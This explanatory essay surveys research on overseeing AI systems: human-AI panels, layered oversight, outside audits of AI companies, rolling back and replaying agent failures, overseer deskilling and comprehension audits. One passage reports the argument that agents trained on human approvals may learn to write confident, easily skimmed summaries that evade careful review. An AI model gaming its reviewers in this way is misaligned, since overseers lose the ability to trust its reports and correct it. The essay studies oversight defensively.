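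In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the agents' work, since they had the necessary knowledge from working on the same problems.

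The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions themselves, and the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues say anonymous peer review would have been less reliable, because reviewers are overloaded and their verdicts vary widely. The original authors knew which approaches had failed and what a good answer might look like. However, their review was not blind, and they may have judged approaches unlike their own too harshly. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents succeed at such work.

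This method needs people who have recently done the same work and have not published it, so it cannot routinely check thousands of results. But it can test checkers that are easier to run. If an AI judge had praised the two papers that the original authors rejected, that would be a reason not to rely on it for similar research.

The benefits agency's disagreements are easier to settle, but a third opinion on the same file is not always the best way. If two officers read a regulation differently, they need a ruling from someone with authority to interpret it, and the agency should also apply that ruling to earlier claims. If they disagree about whether 6,000 euros was income or a gift, a third officer can only guess again from the bank statement, while a phone call to the claimant or a letter from her aunt would provide new evidence.

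Checkers sometimes agree because they rely on the same source. If the tax office has put another person's wages in a claimant's record, the automated system, a second AI system and a careful officer will all calculate the same wrong income from it. A third reviewer who receives only disagreements will never see the claim.

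## Panels, outside auditors and layered oversight

An agency can avoid relying on one officer's judgement by appointing a panel and letting the majority decide. Suppose three officers judge each claim separately, each is wrong about 20% of claims, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is wrong if all three officers are wrong (0.2^3 = 0.8%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.2^2 × 0.8 = 9.6%), for a total of 10.4%. That is about half the error rate of a single officer, for three times the work. If the three officers always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

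Officers can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims depend on a confusing rule that each officer gets wrong 60% of the time, while each gets only 10% of the other 800 claims wrong. One officer then makes 120 + 80 = 200 mistakes, or 20% as before. A panel of three makes only about 22 mistakes on the 800 easier claims, but it makes about 130 on the 200 difficult ones, compared with 120 for one officer, because voting strengthens whichever view is more common, even if it is wrong. The panel's overall error rate is 15.2%.

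A panel benefits from members who find different things difficult. A person and an AI model may differ more in this way than two people do.

### Physicians and language models on the same cases

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested such mixed groups on medical diagnosis. The data came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on written descriptions of patients. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers to 2,133 cases, and each answer listed one or more possible diagnoses in order of probability. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for the five most probable diagnoses.

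The doctors and models did not discuss the cases or see each other's answers. A program translated their wording into standard medical terms and gave each diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. It then weighted these points according to how accurate the doctor or model that produced the list had been on other cases.

Suppose two doctors and a model rank possible diagnoses, with equal weight given to each ranking. A diagnosis gets one point for first place and half a point for second. One doctor ranks pneumonia first and pulmonary embolism second. The other ranks heart failure first and embolism second, while the model ranks embolism first. Embolism gets two points and the other diagnoses get one each, so the group chooses embolism although neither doctor ranked it first.

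Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians. Adding a single physician still improved every model's results. Mixed groups also did better than groups of only physicians or only models. A group of physicians gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another physician.

Mixed groups did well because physicians and models made different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off 34% to 54% of their lists, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, usually in first place. The models agreed with each other more than with the physicians, especially when both sides were wrong. This fits the earlier evidence that language models make correlated errors.

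The models could add less to a larger group of physicians. Five physicians together missed the correct diagnosis in only 22% of cases, and a model named it in 17% to 32% of those.

These results probably overstate the benefit in a hospital. Editors had chosen the cases partly for their educational value, which may have excluded both very common and very rare problems, and the researchers left out cases with images. Zöller and colleagues describe the improvement as an upper bound for clinical practice. The models are also several generations old, and a physician may have less to add to a model that misses fewer diagnoses.

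### Why people advised by AI often do worse

A review of 106 experiments seems to point the other way. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

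The result depended on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People advised by AI |
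|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One possible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI's advice on it. People who struggled to recognise fake reviews may have overruled the AI in the wrong cases.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different ways of combining judgements. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. In the diagnosis study, a program combined separate answers by a fixed rule, so nobody had to decide whom to believe. A doctor who had seen GPT-4's list first might have abandoned a correct diagnosis of her own. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever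 for boosting human–AI synergy*. They describe the gains from combining independent judgements statistically as well documented, but say researchers understand much less about when people benefit from AI advice.

The number of possible answers probably also matters. The medical vocabulary that Zöller and colleagues used contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong diagnoses tend to differ from each other while correct ones match. A benefits officer and an AI model that can only grant or refuse a claim will give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. The agency should therefore expect less from a mixed panel than the diagnosis study might suggest.

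Practice could make advice more useful. Berger and colleagues reviewed the 74 papers behind the 106 experiments and found that only ten included conditions that gave participants the correct answer after each case. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session without any practice. When the AI explained its advice but participants never learned the correct answers, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. With both explanations and correct answers, they did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that figure included zero.

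None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something other than feedback may explain the difference. Still, a benefits officer who confirms a refusal rarely finds out whether it was right. Sending the results of audits and appeals to the officers who handled the claims would take little effort and might help them learn when to distrust the system.

### Deciding which cases people see

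Few organisations can have a panel review every case. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking a second doctor only when the first doctor disagrees with the models or is unsure. When an AI agent passes its uncertain cases to a person, the amount of human work depends on whether the agent is less confident when it is wrong.

*READY or Not* compared 16 agents on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Without human help, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. If the same gap held at a benefits agency with 100,000 claims a year, choosing the slightly more accurate agent would give officers 9,600 extra reviews, or 4,800 hours of work at half an hour each.

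### Three layers of oversight

Someone also has to look for patterns across cases and have the power to stop the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by Gaube, Langer and colleagues, divides oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person watches individual outputs and can correct or block one before it does harm. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs over days or weeks and can lead to retraining or redesigning the system. Compliance oversight enforces the law and any contracts.

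Overseers in each layer monitor the system, assess risk, decide what to do and intervene. They can also ask another layer for help. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist can correct one AI-generated report, a safety officer can notice a recurring error, and a governance committee can restrict the AI to certain groups of patients.

Gaube and colleagues use a hypothetical hiring system as an example. Applicants record answers to interview questions, software transcribes the recordings, and an AI model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants rates their suitability from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, particularly for people whose first language is not English, and transcription errors can lower the rating.

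| Layer | Overseer | What the overseer watches | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality, transcription errors and accents for each applicant | Ignore the rating, assess the applicant independently and report the problem |
| Systemic | Technician | Technical benchmarks and differences in ratings between groups | Warn the others and stop the rating software |
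| Compliance | Compliance officer | Problems that may amount to unfair treatment | Warn the others, stop the rating software and suggest a remedy |

Suppose an applicant has a strong accent and a poor microphone. The hiring manager sees a warning about the transcript, watches the recording and makes her own assessment. This helps the applicant, but she cannot stop the software from misjudging the next one. The technician can do that once the ratings show that applicants with a certain first language regularly score lower. The compliance officer then decides whether the difference amounts to unfair treatment.

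When Gaube and colleagues filled in the details of this plan, they found that responsibility could be diffused between two formally designated overseers, because each might assume that the other would act. For example, the technician and the compliance officer can both stop the software, but the plan sets no threshold at which either must do so.

The hiring manager's position is also difficult. She both uses and oversees the system, and she answers to a group leader for hiring quickly. With many applicants and little time, she may miss cases where she should ignore the rating. The plan also gives applicants no way to object, although an applicant may be the only person who knows that her microphone failed halfway through an answer.

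The benefits agency could avoid some of these problems by giving each task to a named person or office:

- An audit office outside the benefits department draws the random samples, so that managers with production targets cannot choose which claims it examines.
- Officers judge the sampled claims without seeing the system's decisions.
- An appeals office hears individual objections and statistical challenges, and tells the audit office when the same complaint keeps coming up.
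- A named director must suspend automated refusals if the audit shows that the error rate is above an agreed limit.

Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for planning oversight and finding gaps in it. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but only by filling in a template for each. They did not measure whether organisations with three layers of oversight prevent more harm than organisations with one.

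### Public approval before a system is used

Adding layers of oversight leaves open whether an agency should use the system at all. Green argues that requiring human oversight can reassure the public about a faulty algorithm and let agency leaders blame the official who failed to correct it. He therefore proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify an important algorithm and then obtain democratic approval before using it.

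The agency must first show in its written justification that the algorithm does not cross a "red line", such as by violating fundamental rights. The agency then considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests for the task and its code, training data and development are open to inspection.

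Adding up a claimant's income requires little discretion, so a well-tested program could do most or all of it. Deciding whether an unusual illness justifies an exemption requires much more, so people should make that decision. The agency should give them algorithmic advice only if experiments show that it helps. If the algorithm is also untrustworthy, Green would leave it out.

The agency must also show that its staff can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests starting with inexpensive experiments on members of the public, then testing the officials who would use the algorithm. Once it is in use, the agency would continue to record when officials overrule it and check, for example, whether they do so more often for one racial group.

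An elected or otherwise accountable body then reviews the published justification. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already must submit a report to the council and get its approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a procedure like the one for new regulations, in which an agency publishes its proposal, invites comments and must respond to them. After a failure, the public could ask the agency's leaders why they adopted the algorithm, instead of asking only why an officer did not catch its mistake.

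The most obvious objection is that this takes time and money. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how the United States revised its limit for fine particles in the air. Changing one number took three years, and officials had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page introduction to the new rule. Reviewing one city's software should be much simpler than setting a national pollution limit. But US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Applying Green's procedure to only those 445 would still take a great deal of work.

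Updates make the problem worse, because an agency that needed approval for every change might put off correcting a known fault. Caputo proposes a rule specifying which changes to a model are important enough to require a new procedure. He also wants agencies to keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests and versions. He wants courts to give more weight to the decisions of agencies that have audited their systems properly, so that one audit could support many decisions. The proposal is untested, and somebody would still have to judge whether the audit was good enough.

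Another objection is capture, where a reviewing body comes to serve the organisations it is supposed to review. Under Green's plan, the agency that wants the algorithm writes the case for it, perhaps with test results from the company selling it. That company can afford to send lawyers and engineers to every hearing, while people on benefits usually cannot.

Publication and a vote by elected representatives offer some protection. Green regards real public authority as essential because agencies and companies often ignore concerns when they are free to. However, a council that approves an algorithm on weak evidence gives it the same false legitimacy that Green criticises in human oversight. The council would have a stronger basis for its decision if someone independent had tested the agency's claims.

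### Outside auditors of AI companies

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models make many safety claims that outsiders cannot check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a company grants deeper access, it usually does so under an individual contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The company can then strongly influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what the assessors may publish.

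Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts examine a company's confidential information and check its claims and practices. These audits would cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm before its release, for instance if someone steals it or it malfunctions while employees are using it. Depending on the purpose, the auditors might interview staff and inspect a model's internal workings, its training records, the company's use of computing power and the minutes of safety decisions. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its own premises.

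The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on a particular system. At higher levels, they make fewer assumptions and examine more of the company.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Recommended starting point for all developers of frontier AI |
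| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Greater confidence than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even after a favourable audit at either of the two feasible levels, the company may therefore have seriously misled the auditors. An audit report should state its level clearly, or readers may overestimate the assurance it gives. Methods such as re-running parts of a training run could eventually reduce the need to trust a company's records, but Brundage and colleagues expect the higher levels to need further research and trials.

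Audits of AI companies also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when they no longer apply. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as management, do extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily.

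Auditors may be reluctant to criticise a company that pays them and can choose someone else next time. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. It also recommends a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. Another body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as a US board oversees the firms that audit listed companies.

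Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Companies could, for example, pay into a common fund from which a public body hires the auditors. This would weaken the financial pressure on auditors, but they would still need the company to let them in. If access is voluntary, the company can respond to a critical report by allowing less access next time. An auditor therefore needs both secure funding and a right of access that the company cannot withdraw.

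Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits. Their criticism of current practice may still be right, and their proposal would also subject auditors to closer supervision. But this possible conflict of interest is a reason to look for evidence that audits find problems companies would otherwise have missed or hidden, rather than judge the plan only by how thorough it sounds.

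### Shared records and slow decisions

Adding overseers can reduce protection if each becomes less careful. Suppose one officer who knows nobody else will check finds 80% of errors and misses 20%. If two officers rely on each other and each finds only 50%, together they miss 25%, even if their mistakes are unrelated. Giving officers test claims with known errors would show whether this is happening.

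Several layers can also fail together because they use the same records. Suppose three layers each find 90% of the errors that appear in the system's log, and their misses are unrelated. Only 0.1% of those errors would escape all three. But if 5% of all errors never appear in the log, at least 5% will escape no matter how many layers check it. At least one layer, or an outside auditor, therefore needs a separate source, such as the bank's payment records or complaints from claimants.

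Passing a problem from one layer to the next also takes time. In the earlier example, a software update raised the agency's failure rate from 2% to 6%. Suppose a technician reviews the figures once a month and reports to a committee that meets every three months, and only the committee can suspend the system. In the worst case, the committee suspends it four months after the update. The system decides about 33,000 claims in that time, and the update causes roughly 1,300 additional wrong decisions. If the technician could suspend automated refusals until the committee met, the update would cause at most about 330.

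## From finding an error to stopping and correcting the system

Suspending automated refusals prevents further harm, but the people the system has already refused still haven't been paid. After finding a fault, an agency has to confirm it, work out which decisions it affected, stop or restrict the system, undo the effects and decide the affected claims again, while new claims keep arriving.

From the 40 errors in its random sample of 2,000 claims, the agency can estimate that the system made roughly 2,000 wrong decisions over the year. It can correct those 40 as soon as a second officer has confirmed them, which takes 20 hours. But it can't tell from the sample which claimants received the other 1,960 or so, and the system makes about 38 more wrong decisions every week.

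### Finding the other wrong decisions

The officers look for what the 40 errors have in common. Suppose 22 of them concern the disability exemption, which applies to only a tenth of all claims, and in 20 of those 22 the doctor's certificate arrived on paper. The system apparently reads only electronic certificates. The agency now has three ways to search the 98,000 claims outside the sample.

| Claims the officers review | Number | Hours | Wrong decisions found | Hours per wrong decision |
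|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98,000 | 49,000 | 1,960 | 25 |
| All with a disability exemption | 9,800 | 4,900 | 1,078 | 4.5 |
| Only those with a paper certificate | 1,200 | 600 | 980 | 0.6 |

The narrowest search takes 600 hours and finds half of the remaining errors, but it is possible only if the agency recorded how each certificate arrived. Without that record, officers have to redo the whole class of exemption claims, which takes nearly five times the agency's annual budget for checking. After a narrower search, officers should also review a random sample of the exemption claims it left out, in case the fault is wider than they think.

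If the system is an ordinary program, the agency can correct it, enter the missing certificates and run all the old claims again. Officers then need to review only the claims whose result changes. But the new run reveals only the errors that the correction removes, so about 1,000 wrong decisions with other causes remain, and most of those claimants will have to appeal.

### Keeping the service running

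If the agency switches the system off completely, officers must decide about 1,900 claims a week, which takes 960 hours, the work of about thirty full-time staff. If they take over only the exemption claims, they need about 96 hours a week, or about 12 if they take only those with paper certificates. The agency can therefore withdraw all exemption claims from the system on the first day, when it knows only where the errors cluster, and return most of them after confirming the cause.

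Claimants waiting for an officer need money in the meantime. The agency could pay them provisionally, but it would then have to reclaim or write off the money paid to those the officer later refuses. It should decide before a failure how to handle provisional payments and who may order the restriction, because officials will be reluctant to make either decision for the first time during a crisis.

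Reversing a refusal does not undo all its effects. If the system refuses a claim in March and an officer approves it in September, the agency can pay the claimant for the six months missed, but the claimant may already have borrowed money for the rent or lost the flat. Other offices may also have acted on the refusal, for example by ending the claimant's reduced bus fare. The agency needs a record of who received each decision so that it can send them the correction.

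The corrected system should not decide exemption claims again until it passes a test. Officers should test it on a fresh random sample rather than on the 20 known errors, because the programmers will have made sure that it handles those.

### Undoing the actions of AI agents

Errors are harder to undo when an AI agent acts by itself in several systems. It may change a shared file, send an email and cancel a flight booking within a minute. Someone can restore the file from a saved copy, but the email stays in the recipient's inbox, and the airline may have already resold the seat.

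In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined what the public can learn about such problems from 46 research papers on agent systems and 17 other sources, such as technical manuals and governance frameworks.

| Function | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 |
| A checkpoint before actions with serious consequences | 6 | 40 |
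| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

Only two documents clearly described recovery or rollback, meaning the return of a system to an earlier state. Many others mentioned saved copies or error handling without explaining which effects outside the system someone could reverse. Shi and DiFranzo did not count simple retries as recovery. If an agent has sent a refund to the wrong customer, repeating the task may send a second wrong refund.

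The count shows that it is much easier to find out what agents can do than how anyone would repair any damage they cause. It is not an estimate of how many agents lack a recovery procedure, because one person did most of the classification, the sample favoured documents with a lot of technical detail, and companies may have procedures they do not publish.

Detailed records can also be useless to the people affected. If an agent cancels a traveller's booking by mistake, the traveller may not know that an agent was involved, or which action to contest. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each action one identifier that links it to its permission, evidence, checks, repair and appeal. They also recommend placing checks just before changes that are hard to reverse, since asking for approval at every step would lead people to approve by habit.

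### Replaying a failure with one change

To repair a system, someone has to know what went wrong. With the benefits program, an officer can test whether the certificate's format led to a refusal by entering a paper certificate as an electronic one and running the claim again. If the claim is now approved and every other detail stayed the same, the refusal depended on the format.

An AI agent may behave differently on every run, so a single successful repeat proves little. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, allowed for this by testing each proposed correction five times. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, in which agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock. When an agent failed a task, another AI model read the complete record, chose one step and proposed a different action for it. For each of the five runs, the researchers restored the simulation to its state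 just before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue alone.

They also restored the same state and repeated the agent's original action five times, as a placebo. The score is

causal repair = success rate after the new action - success rate after the original action.

The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover without help, and a diagnosis should get no credit for those recoveries. Agents completed 27.7% of failed runs that were restarted at random steps with the original action.

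In one task, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models proposed a better email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one in five after its original email. Another model changed a refund amount one step earlier, a diagnosis that might have looked reasonable without a test. The agent then failed every time, although it had succeeded in three of five attempts with the original amount.

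Across 62 failures that the agents had repeated, the highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). The differences between the 13 models were too uncertain to rank them. For five of the failures, no model could make the repair with a single action.

Explaining a failure afterwards is also different from preventing it. In a second experiment, five models monitored runs step by step and could replace one action just before it became irreversible, without being told whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol had raised the success rate by 45.2 points when diagnosing the completed failures, but by only 30.6 points when monitoring the same runs live. It often intervened early by making the agent read a document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear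 difference between them, so an organisation should test each model in the role that model will have.

A repair can work without identifying the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Correcting the amount fixes this case, but the agent may skip the policy again, so someone responsible for thousands of cases also needs to find the earlier mistake.

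The method requires a complete saved state and an automatic way to tell success from failure. A company can save the state of its software, but it cannot undo effects outside the software, such as a customer having read an email. It would have to replay the failure in a copy of the system and repair the real effects separately. The results also come from a single simulation, and 41 of the 62 failures came from the same small model.

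### Losing the skill to take over

The plan to have three officers take over the exemption claims works only if three officers still know how to decide them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this difficulty among people who supervise automated industrial plants. If the automatic control fails, an operator has to diagnose the fault, choose between shutting down and recovering, and perhaps run the process by hand. An experienced operator can bring the plant to a new output level with few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting. These skills deteriorate without use, and automation removes most of the occasions to use them. An expert who has only watched screens for years may therefore perform like a beginner when the control system fails, which is likely to happen in an unusual situation.

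Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce long plans and records faster than anyone can study them. Overseers get used to approving, their knowledge of the work fades, and automation bias affects their decisions more. If a developer then trains the agent on those approvals, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries instead of acting correctly, which makes good oversight even harder.

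The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment, so it does not establish how quickly professional overseers lose their skill. A small experiment supports part of the argument. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. They readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but often missed faults that passed the available checks, while remaining highly confident. In separate interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said their coding skills were "getting rusty". The experiment did not follow anyone long enough to measure a loss of skill.

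Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers regularly do the work without AI, rotate between tasks, and record their own view before seeing the agent's. Managers can also plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether overseers catch them. The benefits agency's random audits already give officers some of this practice, because they decide those claims blind. If ten officers share the 1,000 hours, each gets 100 hours of practice a year. The agency should rotate the work among everyone who might have to take over, and make sure they see enough exemption claims.

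Some people expect users to adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorise a series of actions already under way. People may still get better at judging these requests with practice, but only if they find out when they were wrong.

### Learning a task with AI

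New staff may never acquire the skill. In a randomised experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without AI assistance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about 77% of the engineers without AI did better than the average engineer with it. Shen and Tamkin found that AI use weakened conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, all of which engineers need to repair a system.

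Screen recordings suggested that engineers who engaged with the AI's explanations learned more than those who delegated the task to it. However, the engineers chose how to use the AI, so differences between them may explain part of this result. Trials with 1,222 participants found a similar pattern. AI assistance improved immediate performance but reduced later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

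A study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite overall. Access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who benefited had mainly used the assistant to explain concepts. These studies measured learning over short periods, not whether experts forget what they know. They suggest that an agency should let trainees ask an AI to explain a rule but have them decide their first claims themselves.

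### Comprehension audits

A company that relies on AI-written code may not know whether its engineers could still repair that code. Bodkin and colleagues propose checking this with comprehension audits, which they designed for companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI. An independent auditor selects a piece of work, and the people responsible for it explain it without AI help.

An audit covers one "contribution", a piece of work with a common purpose, such as a new method of training a model. A contribution may consist of hundreds of small code changes spread over many pull requests, or of hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted the result are responsible for all of it, however much AI wrote.

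The auditors need the expertise of technical staff and access to the company's code, documents and plans. They choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team that produces three times as much code while its reviewers comment less. They study each contribution and prepare questions without telling the team. Then they call a meeting at short notice, so the team cannot learn the work from scratch beforehand.

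The meeting resembles an oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. The team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers. For each important aspect, at least one team member must be able to answer questions. The standard is highest for the design, the code and the decisions made along the way, and somewhat lower for the results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if researchers in the field don't know.

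The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for closing a less serious gap. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the team has shown the auditors that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the department loses its right to release anything, and the company must roll back affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues during the appeal. The company must not punish individuals for a poor result, so that people have less reason to hide gaps.

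Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with an invented team whose software compares versions of a model and automatically passes on the best one. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software ignores runs that stop early. When an auditor asks where the code does this, a colleague finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with typical values. An unfinished run could therefore win, and nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails, although colleagues had reviewed every pull request and all automatic tests had passed.

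In another invented case, an engineer gives a weak reason for dismissing an odd test result but understands what happened and admits the weakness when questioned. That team passes with recommendations. The audit tests whether people understand their work, and a team can understand its work and still make poor scientific judgements.

### How many audits, and whether they would work

According to the detection formula for spot-checks, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a team fails on 25% of its contributions. If the team fails on 5%, 17 audits have only a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. If auditors overlook half of the failures, reaching 99% at the 25% failure rate takes 35 audits instead of 17.

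The case for testing understanding rests partly on the decline in review comments that Bodkin and colleagues measured in open-source AI projects. Formal review declined less than comments did. People other than the author still reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use. That gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more contributors.

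Formal review fell most sharply among 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. Reviewers looked at about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but fewer than 30% by spring 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all accepted changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. The researchers did not establish how much of this code AI had written. Missing reviews also don't prove that the code's authors failed to understand it, so the proposal relies on questioning them.

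Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits in practice. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. Two auditors would grade each contribution separately, with a target of at least 90% agreement. If the pilot found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the auditors asked the wrong questions. Planting a few contributions that the team is known not to understand would help distinguish the two.

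The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting onboarding. That is roughly 45 auditor hours per audit. At the same pace, 90 audits in three months would occupy about eight full-time auditors. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but few people have the necessary expertise, and some of them already work for the companies they would audit. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to admit embedded evaluators, but neither has agreed to let them test whether staff understand the work.

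Teams might also rehearse their answers, though short notice and follow-up questions make this harder. A team that really masters its code the night before can at least repair it the next day. But the auditors want to know whether somebody understood the work when the company approved it, and last-minute study of one contribution doesn't show whether anyone understands the others. Design notes and comments written at the time are better evidence of that earlier understanding than a fluent answer. An AI could write convincing notes too, so the auditors would have to ask about the reasons behind them.

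A more basic objection is that people may not need to understand work that machines check thoroughly. Some researchers want to automate AI research completely, including its review. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown such review to be safe, and that people should keep overseeing the work until someone does. Their argument puts the burden of proof on the companies but does not show that an engineer's explanation would reveal more faults than a good automatic test.

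How much people need to understand depends on what the other checks cover and what happens when one fails. With a complete Lean proof, a mathematician has to understand the statement but not every step. If a company can return to an earlier working version, an operator can stop a faulty update without understanding its code. For much other software, a failed test shows that something is wrong but not how to fix it, and an earlier version may have the same fault. Somebody then has to find the cause and judge whether a proposed repair is sound. AI models can help, but in the ReplayRCA experiments even the best left many failures unrepaired, and one of its competitors' proposals made matters worse. A company that wants to rely on automatic checks alone should first show that it can recover from planted faults without anyone who understands the work.
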